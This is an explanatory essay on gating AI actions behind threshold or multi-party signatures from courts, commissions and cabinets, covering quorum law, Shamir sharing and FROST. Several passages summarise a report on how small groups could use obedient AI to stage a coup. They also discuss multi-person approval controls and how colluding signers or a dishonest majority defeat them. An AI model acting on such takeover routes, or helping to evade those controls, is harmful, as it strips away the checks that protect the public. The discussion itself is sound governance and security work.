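# Threshold and multi-party signatures for orders from courts, commissions and cabinets to AI systems

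## Collegial bodies, digital signatures and orders to AI

A collegial body is a group whose members hold its legal powers only jointly. Court panels, regulatory commissions, company boards and cabinets all work this way. Whoever carries out such a body's orders needs a way to tell a real order from a forgery or from the private wishes of the chair.

Threshold and multi-party signatures are cryptographic methods that let several people jointly approve one digital message. With these methods, an AI system could take, permit or stop certain actions only after enough members of the responsible body had signed the order. A gate, meaning ordinary software or hardware outside the AI model, would check the signatures before allowing the action, so the check would not depend on the model's judgment.

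### How a body acts in law

A collegial body acts only when its members satisfy its decision rule, the full set of legal conditions for making a decision. Five commissioners who each privately favour a measure have therefore not adopted it. The rule covers the majority, ties, vacancies, disqualification and the quorum, which is the minimum number of members who must take part, however they vote, before the body can act. A decision made under the rule is the body's own, so it binds the members who voted against it and normally stays in force after those who voted for it have left.

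A minority of a body's members can sometimes make a valid decision for the whole body. *Federal Trade Commission v. Flotill Products, Inc.* (1967) concerned an order from the FTC, a U.S. regulator with five seats and, at the time, a quorum of three. Three commissioners took part. All three found that the company had broken one provision of the law, but only two found that it had broken another. An appeals court refused to enforce the order on the second violation, reasoning that three of the five had to agree. The U.S. Supreme Court held that two votes were enough, because a majority of a quorum can act for the whole body if the quorum is a simple majority of its members and no statute provides otherwise.

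The Securities and Exchange Commission had taken the same view of its own powers decades earlier. An internal legal memo, *A majority of a quorum may bind the Commission* (Andresen, 1948), cites a 1937 ruling in which the SEC held to this rule even though the result might have been different with every commissioner present.

Kelley Drye's *Can Two FTC Commissioners of the Same Party Constitute a Quorum?*, a law firm's commentary, quotes former FTC chair Edith Ramirez as saying that the agency's founders believed consensus in a collective body would make for better policy than decisions by a single agency head. But vacancies can leave such a body unable to act, as Bednar (2026) shows in a study of quorum rules across American commissions. Many of the vacancies resulted from presidents claiming a broad power to remove commissioners.

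Suppose a financial regulator is a commission of five members, A, B, C, D and E. Three must take part for a quorum, and a majority of those taking part decides. The regulator uses an AI system that can freeze a bank's outgoing payments within seconds, but only the commission can legally order a freeze. Freezing payments wrongly could ruin a healthy bank, while failing to freeze them when needed could let a failing bank's owners empty it overnight.

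| Members taking part | Votes needed to freeze |
|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | No decision possible |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 |

A and B can therefore freeze the bank if C attends and votes no, but not if C stays at home. If D also attends and votes no, the vote is tied at two to two and the freeze fails. The gate in front of the AI system has to handle all of these cases correctly.

### What a digital signature proves

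A digital signature scheme gives each signer two linked keys: a private key, kept secret, for making signatures, and a public key, which anyone can have, for checking them. In the most common schemes, which NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) describes, the signer's device runs the message through a hash function, which condenses it to a short string of fixed length. The device then combines that string with the private key to produce the signature. The recipient hashes the message again and uses the public key to check the result against the signature. If one character of commissioner A's order has changed since A signed it, such as a letter in the bank's name, the check fails.

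A valid signature is very strong evidence, but only that somebody or something used a particular private key on these exact bytes. The recipient can also show the signature to a third party, such as a judge, who can repeat the test without trusting the recipient. This is an improvement on an email or a phone call.

The mathematics of a digital signature does not connect the key to a person. As NIST points out, anyone with a working key pair can sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. The recipient needs a trustworthy record that ties the key to an identity and, for a commission, also to an office. That record is the roster, the authenticated list of who holds each seat at a given moment and that person's public key. If the roster were corrupted, a gate would accept valid signatures from the wrong people.

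The mathematics also does not connect the key to anyone's intentions. A column on digital signatures in Communications of the ACM argued that a signature made with Alice's key does not prove that Alice signed, because she can use the key only through her computer. Malicious code on the computer can sign documents without her knowledge. Requiring a fingerprint for every signature does not prevent this, because the code can wait until she approves one document and then sign a different one. Commissioner C could read an order for a one-day freeze on the screen, touch the sensor, and unknowingly put a valid signature on an order with no end date.

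The column proposed that businesses dealing with each other turn their signing computers into single-function devices, keep them off the network and let only approved people near them. The two businesses would also list their signing keys in a paper contract, and that list is effectively a roster. These precautions seem quite reasonable for five commissioners with the power to shut down a bank, though they sound like a lot of trouble for ordinary commerce.

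Even with a perfect device, a valid signature does not show that C understood the order, agreed to it freely, or had any authority to vote on it. C's signature will still verify if somebody threatened C's family to get it, or if C left office last week and nobody has updated the roster.

Requiring three signatures instead of one makes an attack much harder, at least if the members keep their keys on separate devices in separate places, because the attacker must steal three keys or coerce their holders. It protects much less against shared mistakes, since five commissioners who all rely on the same misleading staff briefing will all validly sign a bad order.

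### Three ways to sign together

The simplest method is to collect separate signatures. Each member signs the order with an ordinary personal key, and the gate checks every signature against the roster and counts them. This needs no new cryptography and leaves a record of who signed. Programmers can write whatever counting rule the law requires into the gate. The total size of the signatures grows with the number of signers, but this hardly matters for a commission of five.

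A multisignature combines the signatures of several known signers on one message into a single short signature. Each member still has a personal key, and the gate still needs the identities of the members who signed. The main gain is compactness, which is valuable in a system that handles thousands of signers but has almost no value for a small body.

A threshold signature scheme gives the whole group one public key. Each of the n members holds a key share, a piece of the group's private key that is useless alone, and any t of them can together produce one signature under the group key. *MPTS 2026 and the NIST Threshold Call* (Brandão, 2026) outlines how a scheme splits the key into secret shares and the parties then compute the signature without reassembling the key. Because no single device holds the whole key, a thief cannot get it by stealing one device. Some of these schemes also produce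 signatures that pass the standard test for an ordinary signature, so the gate needs only one stored key and no special software. The drawback is that t is fixed, while the number of votes the example commission needs varies with attendance.

Threshold signing is also less settled than ordinary signing. In January 2026 NIST, the American standards agency, opened a public call for threshold schemes. Brandão counted 26 preview proposals from 23 teams in the first round. NIST intends the call to build up reference material and will not pick a winning standard.

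### From company cheques to group keys

The idea of dividing a key among officeholders is almost as old as public-key cryptography. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock their documents in a cabinet that any six of them can open together, but no fewer.

Shamir noted that the smallest solution with physical padlocks takes 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist. He proposed instead to split a number mathematically, so that a chosen number of pieces, in any combination, recovers it and one piece fewer reveals nothing about it.

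One of Shamir's examples was a company that signs its cheques digitally. Giving every executive a copy of the signing key is convenient but easy to abuse, while requiring all of them to cooperate on every cheque is safe but impractically slow. Shamir proposed giving each executive a magnetic card with one piece of the key. A signing machine would accept any three cards, temporarily rebuild the key, sign the cheque and then destroy the rebuilt key, so a dishonest executive would need two accomplices. He thought such schemes ideal for groups of "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", a description that also fits some commissions. He wrote that a designer can choose the number of pieces and the number needed to sign so that a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can block it.

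Shamir's machine does briefly hold the complete key. Shamir also treats the group as a set of cardholders and says little about it as an institution. The cryptographer Yvo Desmedt addressed institutions in his CRYPTO '87 paper, *Society and Group Oriented Cryptography*. He observed that people write to a fire department, a board of directors or the US Senate without needing to know its members, whereas The Beatles were a group of particular, well-known people. For institutional groups, he wanted a single public key that would remain valid through ordinary changes of membership.

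Desmedt's paper is mostly about sending encrypted messages to groups, but he also saw the need for joint signing. He suggested that a bank might have one public key for the outside world, while internally a clerk could sign small transactions alone but would need a supervisor's countersignature for large ones. He acknowledged that in one of his designs, if more than half of the members or former members became dishonest, they could stage "a coup" and take over the group's power.

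His early solutions were impractical, as he partly admitted. Desmedt and Frankel (1990), in *Threshold cryptosystems*, gave a workable method for group decryption in which each participant computes a partial result without revealing their share of the key. They objected to rebuilding the key because whoever received all the shares could keep it, and a public key that outsiders already rely on is hard to replace. At the end of the paper they reported that they had also found a threshold signature scheme, in which t of n people sign for a company and anyone with the company's public key can check the result.

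### Why the question arises for AI

None of this early work was about AI, but an argument about obedience connects the two. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group might use advanced AI to seize power, starts from the fact that even dictators rely on other people. Soldiers must follow orders and civil servants must process them, and any of them can refuse or alert somebody outside. Forethought regards people's reluctance to carry out illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. A workforce of AI systems that simply obey would remove that check.

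Such systems can come into use without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military hurriedly buys AI-controlled robots during a confrontation with a rival. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first when the two conflict. The head of state does have legal authority, and it is hard to write down in advance exactly when a machine should disobey.

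Forethought is mainly concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy. The narrower point about refusal also applies to much less capable AI. Suppose the example commission once sent its freeze orders through its own lawyers, an operations desk and the bank's payments staff. A forged order might have failed because somebody found it odd and rang back. If an AI system now does all of that work, anyone who can get it to accept one message can stop the bank's payments.

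Several of Forethought's proposed remedies involve approval by more than one person. Orders to military AI should either pass through multiple officials in the normal hierarchy or require approval from several high-ranking ones, with a possible veto for judges. Larger changes in strategic objectives could need more approvers than small ones. Inside AI companies, models could refuse to help with research that has both legitimate and dangerous uses until several people have approved it. Joint signatures are one way to let a machine check that such a requirement has been met.

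The same Forethought report gives a good reason not to rely on them too heavily. It considers training AI systems to defer to a committee on how to read unclear rules, and warns that full deference could allow the committee itself to stage a coup. Courts do not have that kind of power today, because people would stop deferring to a court whose judgments became unreasonable enough. A gate that accepts any order with enough valid signatures would keep accepting orders however unreasonable they became. Desmedt's dishonest majority remains a problem, and in the example commission two or three people would have to provide the check once provided by everybody who could refuse. Joint signing probably restores only a modest part of the lost protection, which is a reason to also keep the court veto and the rules against illegal orders.

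Dual authorization, or two-person control, is a simpler relative of threshold signatures and is already standard security practice. A sensitive command runs only after two authorized people approve it. NIST includes this control in its general catalogue of security controls, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adopts it in a draft standard for protecting frontier AI systems against the most capable state attackers. The draft emphasizes operations that involve the most capable models or the cryptographic keys that protect them. For operations on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, at least one approver must hold the highest of five clearance levels. Organisations can use either cryptography that splits knowledge of a secret or an approval workflow with several parties.

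NIST's notes on the control, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, describe two problems that a commission would also face. Two approvers can collude, so organisations should consider rotating the duty. Waiting for a second person can also be dangerous when public safety depends on an immediate response.

Dual authorization guards against one rogue or compromised insider, and the draft standard uses it for that purpose. It was not designed to test whether an institution has made a decision. A system that accepted signatures from any two of the five commissioners would satisfy the requirement, but it would let A and B freeze the bank without the other three present.

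## Turning quorum and voting rules into a test

Requiring any three signatures, a majority of the five commissioners, instead of any two would stop A and B from freezing the bank by themselves. But it would also stop them when C attends and votes no, even though a 2–1 vote of three commissioners is a valid decision of the commission.

In *Flotill*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this stricter rule for the FTC. A gate with a 3-of-5 threshold would reimpose the rule on every order that reaches the AI system.

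### Counting the patterns

Leaving abstentions and recusals aside, each of the five commissioners can vote yes, vote no or be absent, so there are 3⁵ = 243 possible patterns for each proposal.

When three members take part, there are ten possible groups, and each can produce a majority for yes in four ways (all three, or any two of them). That gives 40 lawful patterns. When four take part, there are five possible groups, and each can produce a majority in five ways, which gives 25. When all five take part, there are 16 lawful patterns. The decision rule therefore authorizes an order in 81 of the 243 patterns.

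A threshold scheme in which members sign to show agreement counts only the yes votes:

| Votes, yes–no | Patterns | Lawful order? | 3-of-5 threshold | 2-of-5 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more yes | 51 | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2–1 | 30 | Yes | Refuses | Accepts |
| 2–0 | 10 | No quorum | Refuses | Accepts |
| 2–2 | 30 | Tie | Refuses | Accepts |
| 2–3 | 10 | Voted down | Refuses | Accepts |
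| 1 or 0 yes | 112 | No | Refuses | Refuses |

The 3-of-5 threshold never accepts an unlawful order, but it rejects 30 of the 81 lawful ones, all of them passed by 2–1 votes. The 2-of-5 threshold accepts all 81 lawful orders but also 50 unlawful ones, including ten proposals that the full commission voted down.

The patterns are not equally likely. When all five commissioners attend, the 3-of-5 threshold is always right, so a fully staffed commission with good attendance might use it for years without noticing a problem. The problem appears when only three take part, which is also when a commission is short of members and refused orders do it the most harm. Some designers might still prefer that error for drastic actions such as a freeze, since the commission can still look for a third vote after a wrongful refusal. That policy is defensible, but it changes the commission's legal powers,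 which an engineer choosing a parameter has no authority to do.

No other way of counting yes signatures would help. Suppose the gate receives valid signatures from A and B and nobody else. C, D and E may each have voted no or stayed away, which leaves eight possibilities. The gate receives the same two signatures in all eight, but the order is lawful only in the three where exactly one of C, D and E voted no.

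### Why a no vote can help a proposal pass

In cryptography, a group's access structure is the list of all sets of members who can jointly produce a valid signature. For a 3-of-5 threshold, the list contains every set of at least three members. Access structures for signing are monotone, which means that if a set is on the list, every larger set containing it is too. This is because the larger set can leave the extra members' key shares unused.

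The commission's rule is monotone in yes votes, so a proposal that passes will still pass if another commissioner arrives and supports it. The rule is not monotone in attendance. If A and B are in favour, the order becomes lawful when C arrives and votes no, but it fails if D then arrives and also votes no.

C's presence therefore helps the proposal C opposes. A scheme in which members sign only to agree cannot record that C was present but opposed, however many signatures it requires.

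The law lets two members out of five decide, which means a minority can sometimes prevail. Bednar and Phillips (2026), in *Commission Quorums*, describe a similar case in which three members of a five-member body prefer one option and two prefer another, but only one of the three attends the meeting, so the minority wins. They find this tolerable because members who know that their votes would settle the matter can attend. Requiring full attendance would be worse in one respect, since two opponents could then block the other three by staying away. A majority quorum is a compromise between these risks.

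### Signing to take part and signing to agree

The repair is to collect two kinds of signature. Every member who takes part signs a participation statement, and every member in favour also signs a vote for the order. Let P be the set of members taking part, Y the set of those voting yes, and q the quorum. The gate then checks three conditions:

- Y ⊆ P ⊆ roster
- |P| ≥ q
- |Y| > |P|/2

The first condition requires every yes voter to be a participant and every participant to hold a seat. The second requires a quorum, and the third requires more than half of the participants to vote yes. When C attends and votes no, C signs a participation statement but no vote. P then has three members and Y has two, so the order passes. Without C's statement, P has two members and the order fails. The test gives the right answer in all 243 patterns if every participation statement reaches the gate.

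That proviso matters because whoever assembles the file can leave statements out. Suppose A and B vote yes while C and D vote no. If a dishonest clerk omits D's statement, the remaining signatures show a lawful 2–1 decision. Leaving out no votes can disguise every 2–2 and 2–3 vote in this way, and those make up 40 of the 162 unlawful patterns.

A reasonable defence is for each participation statement to name everyone taking part, and for the gate to require matching statements from everyone named. The clerk could then hide D's vote only if C, who has just voted against the order, signed a false list. Faking the attendance would require at least a quorum of dishonest signers, or stolen keys.

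C might also attend, lose the vote and then refuse to sign anything. The gate would then reject a lawful decision, giving C a veto that the law does not. This is much harder to do on purpose if members sign when the meeting opens, before anyone knows the result. C could still stay away and deny the commission its quorum, but the law already allows for that.

The statement also has to use the body's own definition of taking part. All five FTC commissioners heard the oral argument in *Flotill*, but two left before the decision. A replacement had joined by then but declined to participate because he had not heard the argument. The U.S. Supreme Court treated only three commissioners as participants, so neither hearing the argument nor holding a seat on the day of the decision was enough to count as taking part.

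The SEC's *Disposition of Commission Business* (1995) lets members consider a matter one after another, without meeting, when the chair or a designated duty officer thinks joint deliberation is unnecessary. Signed participation fits this procedure well because each member already has to respond individually.

The test omits one common-law condition, that members must receive notice of a meeting. Without this requirement, A and B could wait until D and E were on a plane and then meet with only C. The decision would satisfy the test's three conditions but could still be invalid. A signed and dated notice to every member on the roster would make the requirement easier to check, though a gate cannot easily determine whether the notice was adequate.

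### Three judges and nine justices

For a small court panel, the simple threshold is correct. The US Code's *Assignment of judges; panels; hearings; quorum* (2015) provides for federal appeals panels of three judges and makes a majority of them a quorum. Two judges must agree whether two or three take part, so a 2-of-3 threshold matches the rule in all 27 patterns of votes and absences.

Two judges sometimes decide an appeal assigned to three. A commentary on JD Supra, which publishes law firms' articles, describes *Hupp v. Cook*, a Fourth Circuit appeal. One of the three judges could not take part in the oral argument, so the other two decided the case and reversed the lower court. They also heard two more arguments that day.

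The match does not extend to larger bodies. A fixed threshold is exact only if it equals both a majority of all members and a majority of a bare quorum. It must also be at least as large as the quorum, or a group too small to act could sign. A majority of a quorum is as large as the quorum only when the quorum is one or two. Among bodies with more than one member that decide by a majority of those taking part, a fixed threshold is therefore exact only for those with two or three members and a quorum of two.

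The US Supreme Court has nine seats and a statutory quorum of six. In *Flotill*, the Court noted that Congress had never specified how many of the six must agree. Under the ordinary majority rule, a decision needs four votes when six or seven justices take part and five when eight or nine do. According to a 1948 SEC memo held by the SEC Historical Society, the agency cited the Court's 4–3 decisions, with two justices not participating, when it defended its majority-of-a-quorum rule on appeal.

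A 5-of-9 threshold would wrongly refuse a 4–3 decision. It would also wrongly accept a decision signed by five justices with nobody else taking part, because a quorum is six. The participation test with q set to 6 handles both cases correctly.

Courts need extra care because their rules may differ from those of commissions. The company in *Flotill* argued that a court, unlike other bodies, needs a majority of all its members to agree. The U.S. Supreme Court called this exception doubtful and found that only one of the cited decisions, an 1846 Georgia case, really supported it. But some courts have had such rules. Oklahoma once required three judges of a five-judge court to agree before it could reverse a lower court, so a 3-of-5 threshold would have been exactly right for those reversals.

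### What a tie does

A tied vote counts as a failure to act. The third condition requires more than half, so two votes out of four do not meet it, and the gate leaves things as they were. A tied appeals court likewise usually leaves the lower court's judgment standing.

The effect of a tied vote on the bank depends on what the commission was voting on. A tied vote on imposing a freeze lets payments continue. If the commission has already frozen the bank until further notice, a tied vote on lifting the freeze leaves it in place. If the original order expires after 24 hours unless renewed, a tied vote on renewal lets it end. Commissioners who write an order with no end date are therefore also deciding, perhaps without realizing it, that a future tie will leave the order in force.

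Some bodies let the chair break a tie. Under its rules of procedure, Germany's federal cabinet decides by majority, and the chair's vote decides if the votes are equal. To handle this, the gate would need to accept |Y| = |P|/2 with the chair in Y as an alternative to the third condition. The roster would also have to show who was in the chair, which may change between meetings.

### The rules of 76 American commissions

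All of this assumes that somebody can look up the rule. Bednar and Phillips studied 76 federal commissions and found that the statutes of 35 did not mention a quorum. For 12 of those 35, they found no quorum rule even after requesting procedural rules from commissions.

| Quorum rule | In the statute | Adopted where the statute is silent |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number, or a majority of all seats | 28 | 6 |
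| A majority of members in office | 4 | 9 |
| A "majority", without saying of what | 8 | 6 |
| Something more complicated | 1 | 2 |
| None found | 0 | 12 |

Congress mostly chooses rules that count every seat, filled or not, which makes it harder for a commission to operate with vacancies. Commissions that write their own rules more often count only the members in office. Bednar and Phillips infer that Congress prefers deliberation while commissions prefer to keep working, and the numbers fit that explanation fairly well.

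Voting rules are less common, appearing in only 22 of the statutes. Nine of those require a majority of those present, which is the most common type. Another five require a fixed number of yes votes or a majority of all seats. Most commissions whose statutes lack a voting rule have not adopted a formal one themselves.

Fourteen commissions follow the same common-law rule as the example commission, requiring a fixed quorum and a majority of those present. One is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has five seats and a quorum of three. A 3-of-5 threshold would also block its 2–1 decisions.

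The National Indian Gaming Commission is a better fit for threshold signing because two of its three members must approve any action. Its statute also requires the chair or vice chair to be part of the quorum, but any two members will include one of them as long as both posts are filled. Only nine of the 76 commissions require a fixed number of votes, whether by statute or by their own rules, so a plain threshold would be a natural fit for only a small minority.

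### Whether empty seats count

Suppose two of the five seats on the example commission are vacant. If the quorum is a majority of all seats, the three remaining members must all take part, and an order signed by only two would not be valid. If the quorum is a majority of the members in office, two are enough, and the same order would be binding.

Legal authorities disagree about whether to count vacant seats by default. In company law, a majority of the board means a majority of all its seats. For public bodies, Bednar and Phillips found one standard treatise that counts vacancies, another that leaves them out, and court decisions on both sides.

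The D.C. Circuit considered the dispute in *Falcon Trading Group, Ltd. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1996). The SEC had upheld penalties against a brokerage and its president for refusing to honour two commitments to buy large blocks of stock. The five-seat agency then had only two commissioners, and the brokerage argued that two could not be a quorum. The court disagreed, because Congress had given the SEC broad power to make rules and had not set a quorum. It read *Flotill* as allowing, but not requiring, agencies to follow the common-law rule.

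Bednar and Phillips think courts should instead require a majority of all seats when a statute sets no quorum, and should not let a commission change this under a general power to make rules. Under that approach, the SEC's order against Falcon would have been void. Their best argument is that under a majority-in-office rule, a commission with one member left becomes an agency with one head, which Congress could have created directly. They concede that their approach would more often leave some commissions unable to act, and that it conflicts with the precedents of several appeals courts.

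The gate has to contain one value of q, even if a lawyer would call the question open. Even a well-supported choice can be wrong. Five appeals courts accepted that two members could exercise the powers of the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between unions and employers, before the Supreme Court rejected the arrangement in 2010. It seems sensible for the commission's lawyers to approve the value in writing and for the gate to record which version of the rule it applied, so that people can find the affected orders if a court later disagrees.

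### When the required number changes

For some bodies no single value of q is correct, because the quorum depends on the date or on who is in office. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has five seats. Its statute, which Bednar and Phillips reproduce, sets the following quorum:

| Members in office | Quorum |
|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2, for six months after the vacancy that left only two |
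| 2, after those six months | No quorum possible |

Two commissioners can therefore sign a valid order on the last day of the six months and an invalid one the next day, with the same keys and the same wording. The gate needs a reliable clock and a record of when the third member left. It also needs a record of new appointments, because a fourth member raises the quorum from two to three.

The SEC's quorum rule depends on why a commissioner is missing. *Establishment of Commission Quorum Requirement* (1995) set the quorum at three, with two exceptions. If fewer than three members were in office, all of them made a quorum, even if there was only one. If disqualifications left exactly two members able to consider a matter, those two were enough.

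Suppose the SEC has three members and the gate receives participation statements from two. Under the 1995 rule, those two are a quorum if the third is disqualified because of a conflict of interest, but not if the third is on holiday. A missing signature looks the same in both cases, so the gate also needs a signed record of the disqualification.

The SEC wanted the flexibility because it was down to three members and could not make rules through its usual fallback, which lets a single duty officer act on urgent matters. It also thought that having two qualified members decide together as a commission was more collegial. When two take part, neither can outvote the other. *Understanding the SEC's Quorum Rule*, a 2016 note from the law firm Davis Polk, pointed out that a two-member SEC could make rules if both agreed.

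In 1995 the SEC saw no need to let one commissioner act when all the others were disqualified. It reversed that position on September 30, 2026. *A one-person quorum* (Behar, 2026), an opinion piece, reports that one commissioner is now a quorum when the only other sitting commissioner is disqualified. The SEC called the change internal housekeeping and made it without public comment. Two days later a departure left the SEC with two members, so a single recusal now lets one person act for the whole agency.

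Behar considers this a kind of dictatorship. The change also removes the security benefit of joint signing in these cases. A gate that followed the new rule would accept one commissioner's signature with proof of the other's disqualification, so a thief would need only one commissioner's signing key and a convincing recusal notice.

The FTC has also moved away from the fixed quorum in *Flotill*. Kelley Drye notes that since 2005 the commission's quorum has been a majority of the members who are in office and not recused. With five available members the quorum is still three, but with three it is two.

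One of the Federal Reserve Board's voting rules changes in a similar way. Certain actions need five votes from its seven members. If fewer than five are in office, all must agree, so losing a member can reduce the number of votes needed while giving each remaining member a veto.

The participation test can handle most of these rules if q is calculated from the roster, the disqualifications and the date. The Federal Reserve's rule also needs a different third condition. If members sign separately, these changes take a few lines of ordinary software. A threshold scheme has t built into its key shares, so its members would have to issue new shares whenever t changed, and they would still have the original problem of how to count the dissenter.

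### Rules that name particular members

The word *quorum*, Latin for "of whom", originally referred to particular people rather than a number. It comes from the commissions in which English kings appointed justices of the peace. Bednar and Phillips explain that any two or more justices could determine a felony, but one of them had to be from a named group, such as A, B and C.

This adds a condition to the test. Besides meeting the minimum number, P must include at least one member of the named group. If there are five justices, A to E, and the named ones are A, B and C, a 2-of-5 threshold wrongly accepts only one group, the pair D and E. Every other pair and every group of three or more contains a named justice, so testing could easily miss the error.

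Six of the 76 commissions require particular members to be present or to approve a measure. The Architectural and Transportation Barriers Compliance Board, which writes accessibility standards, needs a quorum of 13 that includes at least seven members of the general public. When the Federal Election Commission has fewer than four members, any action needs approval from at least two members of different parties. To apply these rules, the gate would need a roster that lists each member's category or party along with their public key.

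Britain's "double lock" on surveillance warrants comes from the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. A minister who decides to issue an interception warrant normally needs approval from a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, before the warrant takes effect. A rule that accepted any two signatures from a combined list of ministers and commissioners would be wrong, because it would let two ministers approve a warrant without a commissioner.

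The double lock is a good candidate for joint signing because it is monotone, meaning that an extra minister's signature does not invalidate the approval. The gate could keep one roster of ministers and another of judges, and require one signature from each. The two signatures should have different meanings, because the minister decides that the warrant is necessary and proportionate, while the judge reviews that decision. If both sign only the word "approved", the file does not show that each did the right job.

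### Cabinets that decide without a vote

Germany's cabinet has a quorum and a voting rule, so a gate could test its decisions much as it would test a commission's. Britain's cabinet does not normally vote. Ministers discuss a question, the prime minister sums up the conclusion, and officials record it in the minutes. Ministers who argued against the decision are then expected to support it in public.

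A gate could verify which ministers signed a statement that they took part. But the cabinet reaches its conclusion without a vote, so there are no yes votes to put in Y. Counting the people who spoke in favour could give the wrong result, because a finance minister's objection may matter more than several colleagues' mild support, and the cabinet's conclusion can differ from what a vote would have produced.

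Bednar and Phillips found seven American commissions with no public quorum rule or voting rule. The Council on Environmental Quality, which advises the president, told them that it had no records about either. These bodies may well have settled customs, but a programmer cannot turn a custom into a test until somebody writes it down.

A cabinet could start asking every minister to sign each order to an AI system. This would produce signatures to count, but ministers who now give way quietly would have to sign their approval or be conspicuously missing from the list. The signed orders would therefore reveal disagreements that collective responsibility keeps private.

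The prime minister and the official who keeps the minutes could instead both sign the recorded conclusion. This is closer to existing practice and probably the most workable choice, but it proves only that two people vouch for the record. If the prime minister summed up unfairly and the official went along, both signatures would still be valid.

The cabinet could also send the recorded conclusion to all ministers and delay the order for a few hours, so that any of them can sign an objection. Silence would count as consent, which is fairly close to how consensus works in a meeting. The cabinet would have to decide whether one objection cancels the order or only sends it back for discussion, because cancelling it would give every minister a veto. A few hours might also be too long for an urgent order, such as one meant to stop a bank from being emptied overnight.

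## Choosing a signature scheme

The participation test requires two lists of names, one of the members who took part and one of those who voted yes. Separate signatures provide both lists directly, and multisignatures provide them in a more compact form. An ordinary threshold signature shows only that enough members used their key shares. This difference matters more for a commission or a court than size or speed. Threshold signatures do have advantages, however.

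### Splitting a secret among three judges

Shamir's method for sharing a secret uses the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point does not. Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three judges should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and writes f(x) = 7 + 3x modulo 11, the remainder when 7 + 3x is divided by 11. Judge 1 receives f(1) = 10, Judge 2 receives f(2) = 2 (the remainder of 13), and Judge 3 receives f(3) = 5 (the remainder of 16). The secret is f(0), which the dealer gives to nobody.

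Two judges recover it by multiplying their shares by certain weights and adding the results:

| Judges | Calculation | Modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2×10 − 1×2 = 18 | 7 |
| 1 and 3 | 7×10 + 5×5 = 95 | 7 |
| 2 and 3 | 3×2 − 2×5 = −4 | 7 |

The weights, known as Lagrange coefficients, depend only on which judges take part, so they can be public.

Judge 1 alone learns nothing about the secret from knowing that the line has the value 10 at x = 1, because a line through that point exists for every possible secret from 0 to 10. If the secret were 4, for example, the slope would be 6. For a threshold of three, the dealer uses a parabola instead of a line, and for a threshold of t, a polynomial of degree t − 1. Real systems replace the modulus 11 with a prime of about 76 digits.

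Combining the shares to recover a signing key would expose the key to whoever collects them, so in threshold signing each judge computes with their own share and sends only the result.

### FROST step by step

Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg published FROST, the best-known modern threshold scheme, in 2020. RFC 9591, *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), specifies it in detail. An internet research group backs the specification, but it is not an official standard.

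FROST produces Schnorr signatures, a family that includes the widely used Ed25519. A single signer with private key s picks a fresh random number r, called a nonce, and uses it to compute a value R that does not reveal r. The signer then hashes R, the public key and the message to get a number c, called the challenge, and calculates z = r + c·s. The signature is the pair (R, z). Because r is secret, nobody can work out s from z.

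This formula only multiplies the key by a known number and adds something to it, so several people can each do the calculation on their own share and then add up the answers. The example below shows Judges 1 and 2 signing with the shares above. It disguises a number by raising 2 to that power and taking the remainder modulo 23. Anyone could undo this with such small numbers, but real systems use elliptic curves, where no known method can feasibly undo it on ordinary computers.

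1. **Key generation.** The judges hold the shares 10, 2 and 5. The group public key is the disguised secret, 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 13.
2. **Commitments.** Judge 1's device picks the nonce 6 and sends its disguised form, 18, to a coordinator. Judge 2's device picks 9 and sends 6. The coordinator is a computer that passes messages along and holds no secrets.
3. **Challenge.** The coordinator sends both devices the order and the two commitments. Each device multiplies the commitments, which gives R = 16, and hashes R with the public key and the order. Suppose the challenge comes out as 4.
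4. **Signature shares.** Each device multiplies its key share by its weight and the challenge, then adds its nonce. Judge 1's device gets 6 + 2×10×4 = 86, which leaves 9 modulo 11. Judge 2's gets 9 − 1×2×4 = 1.
5. **Combination.** The coordinator adds 9 and 1 to get z = 10. The signature is (16, 10).

The gate checks that 2 to the power z equals R times the public key to the power c, modulo 23. Here 2¹⁰ and 16 × 13⁴ both leave a remainder of 12 when divided by 23, so the signature is valid.

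The secret 7 never appears in the signing steps. The coordinator sees the answers 9 and 1, but each contains a nonce held only on one judge's device. In the final sum, the nonces add up to a single nonce and the weighted shares add up to the key. With real parameters, the result is a 64-byte signature that any ordinary Ed25519 verifier accepts.

The example leaves out a safeguard called the binding factor, which is a hash of the group key, the message, all the commitments and the signer's own number. In FROST, each device picks two nonces and multiplies the second by this factor, which ties the nonces to one message and one set of signers. Without it, an attacker who opened many signing sessions at once could combine the devices' answers into a signature on an order that nobody approved.

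Connolly and colleagues leave key generation outside the main protocol and describe a version with a dealer in an appendix. The dealer's machine briefly holds the complete key, so everyone has to trust that machine and the people who run it. In distributed key generation, each judge instead makes up a line and privately sends every colleague one point on it. For example, the lines 2 + 5x, 9 + x and 7 + 8x add up to 7 + 3x modulo 11. Each judge adds up the points received and ends with the same share as before, but nobody has ever known the key, 7. For a body whose members may not trust one another, this is clearly better than letting the chair's IT department deal the shares.

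### Running FROST with busy people

A device must never use its nonces twice. Answers made with the same nonces are equations with the same unknowns, and an attacker who collects enough of them can solve for the key share. Connolly and colleagues warn that reuse can expose the complete key. Each device therefore has to store its nonces between the two rounds and then reliably delete them. Even restoring a laptop from yesterday's backup could expose the key, because it could bring back nonces the device has already used.

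A single faulty answer also makes the attempt fail. The coordinator can identify who sent it by checking each answer against a public version of that member's key share. Connolly and colleagues suggest excluding that member from future runs, which makes sense for a broken server. A commission cannot remove a member because her laptop is faulty, but it can try again without her if enough others are willing to sign.

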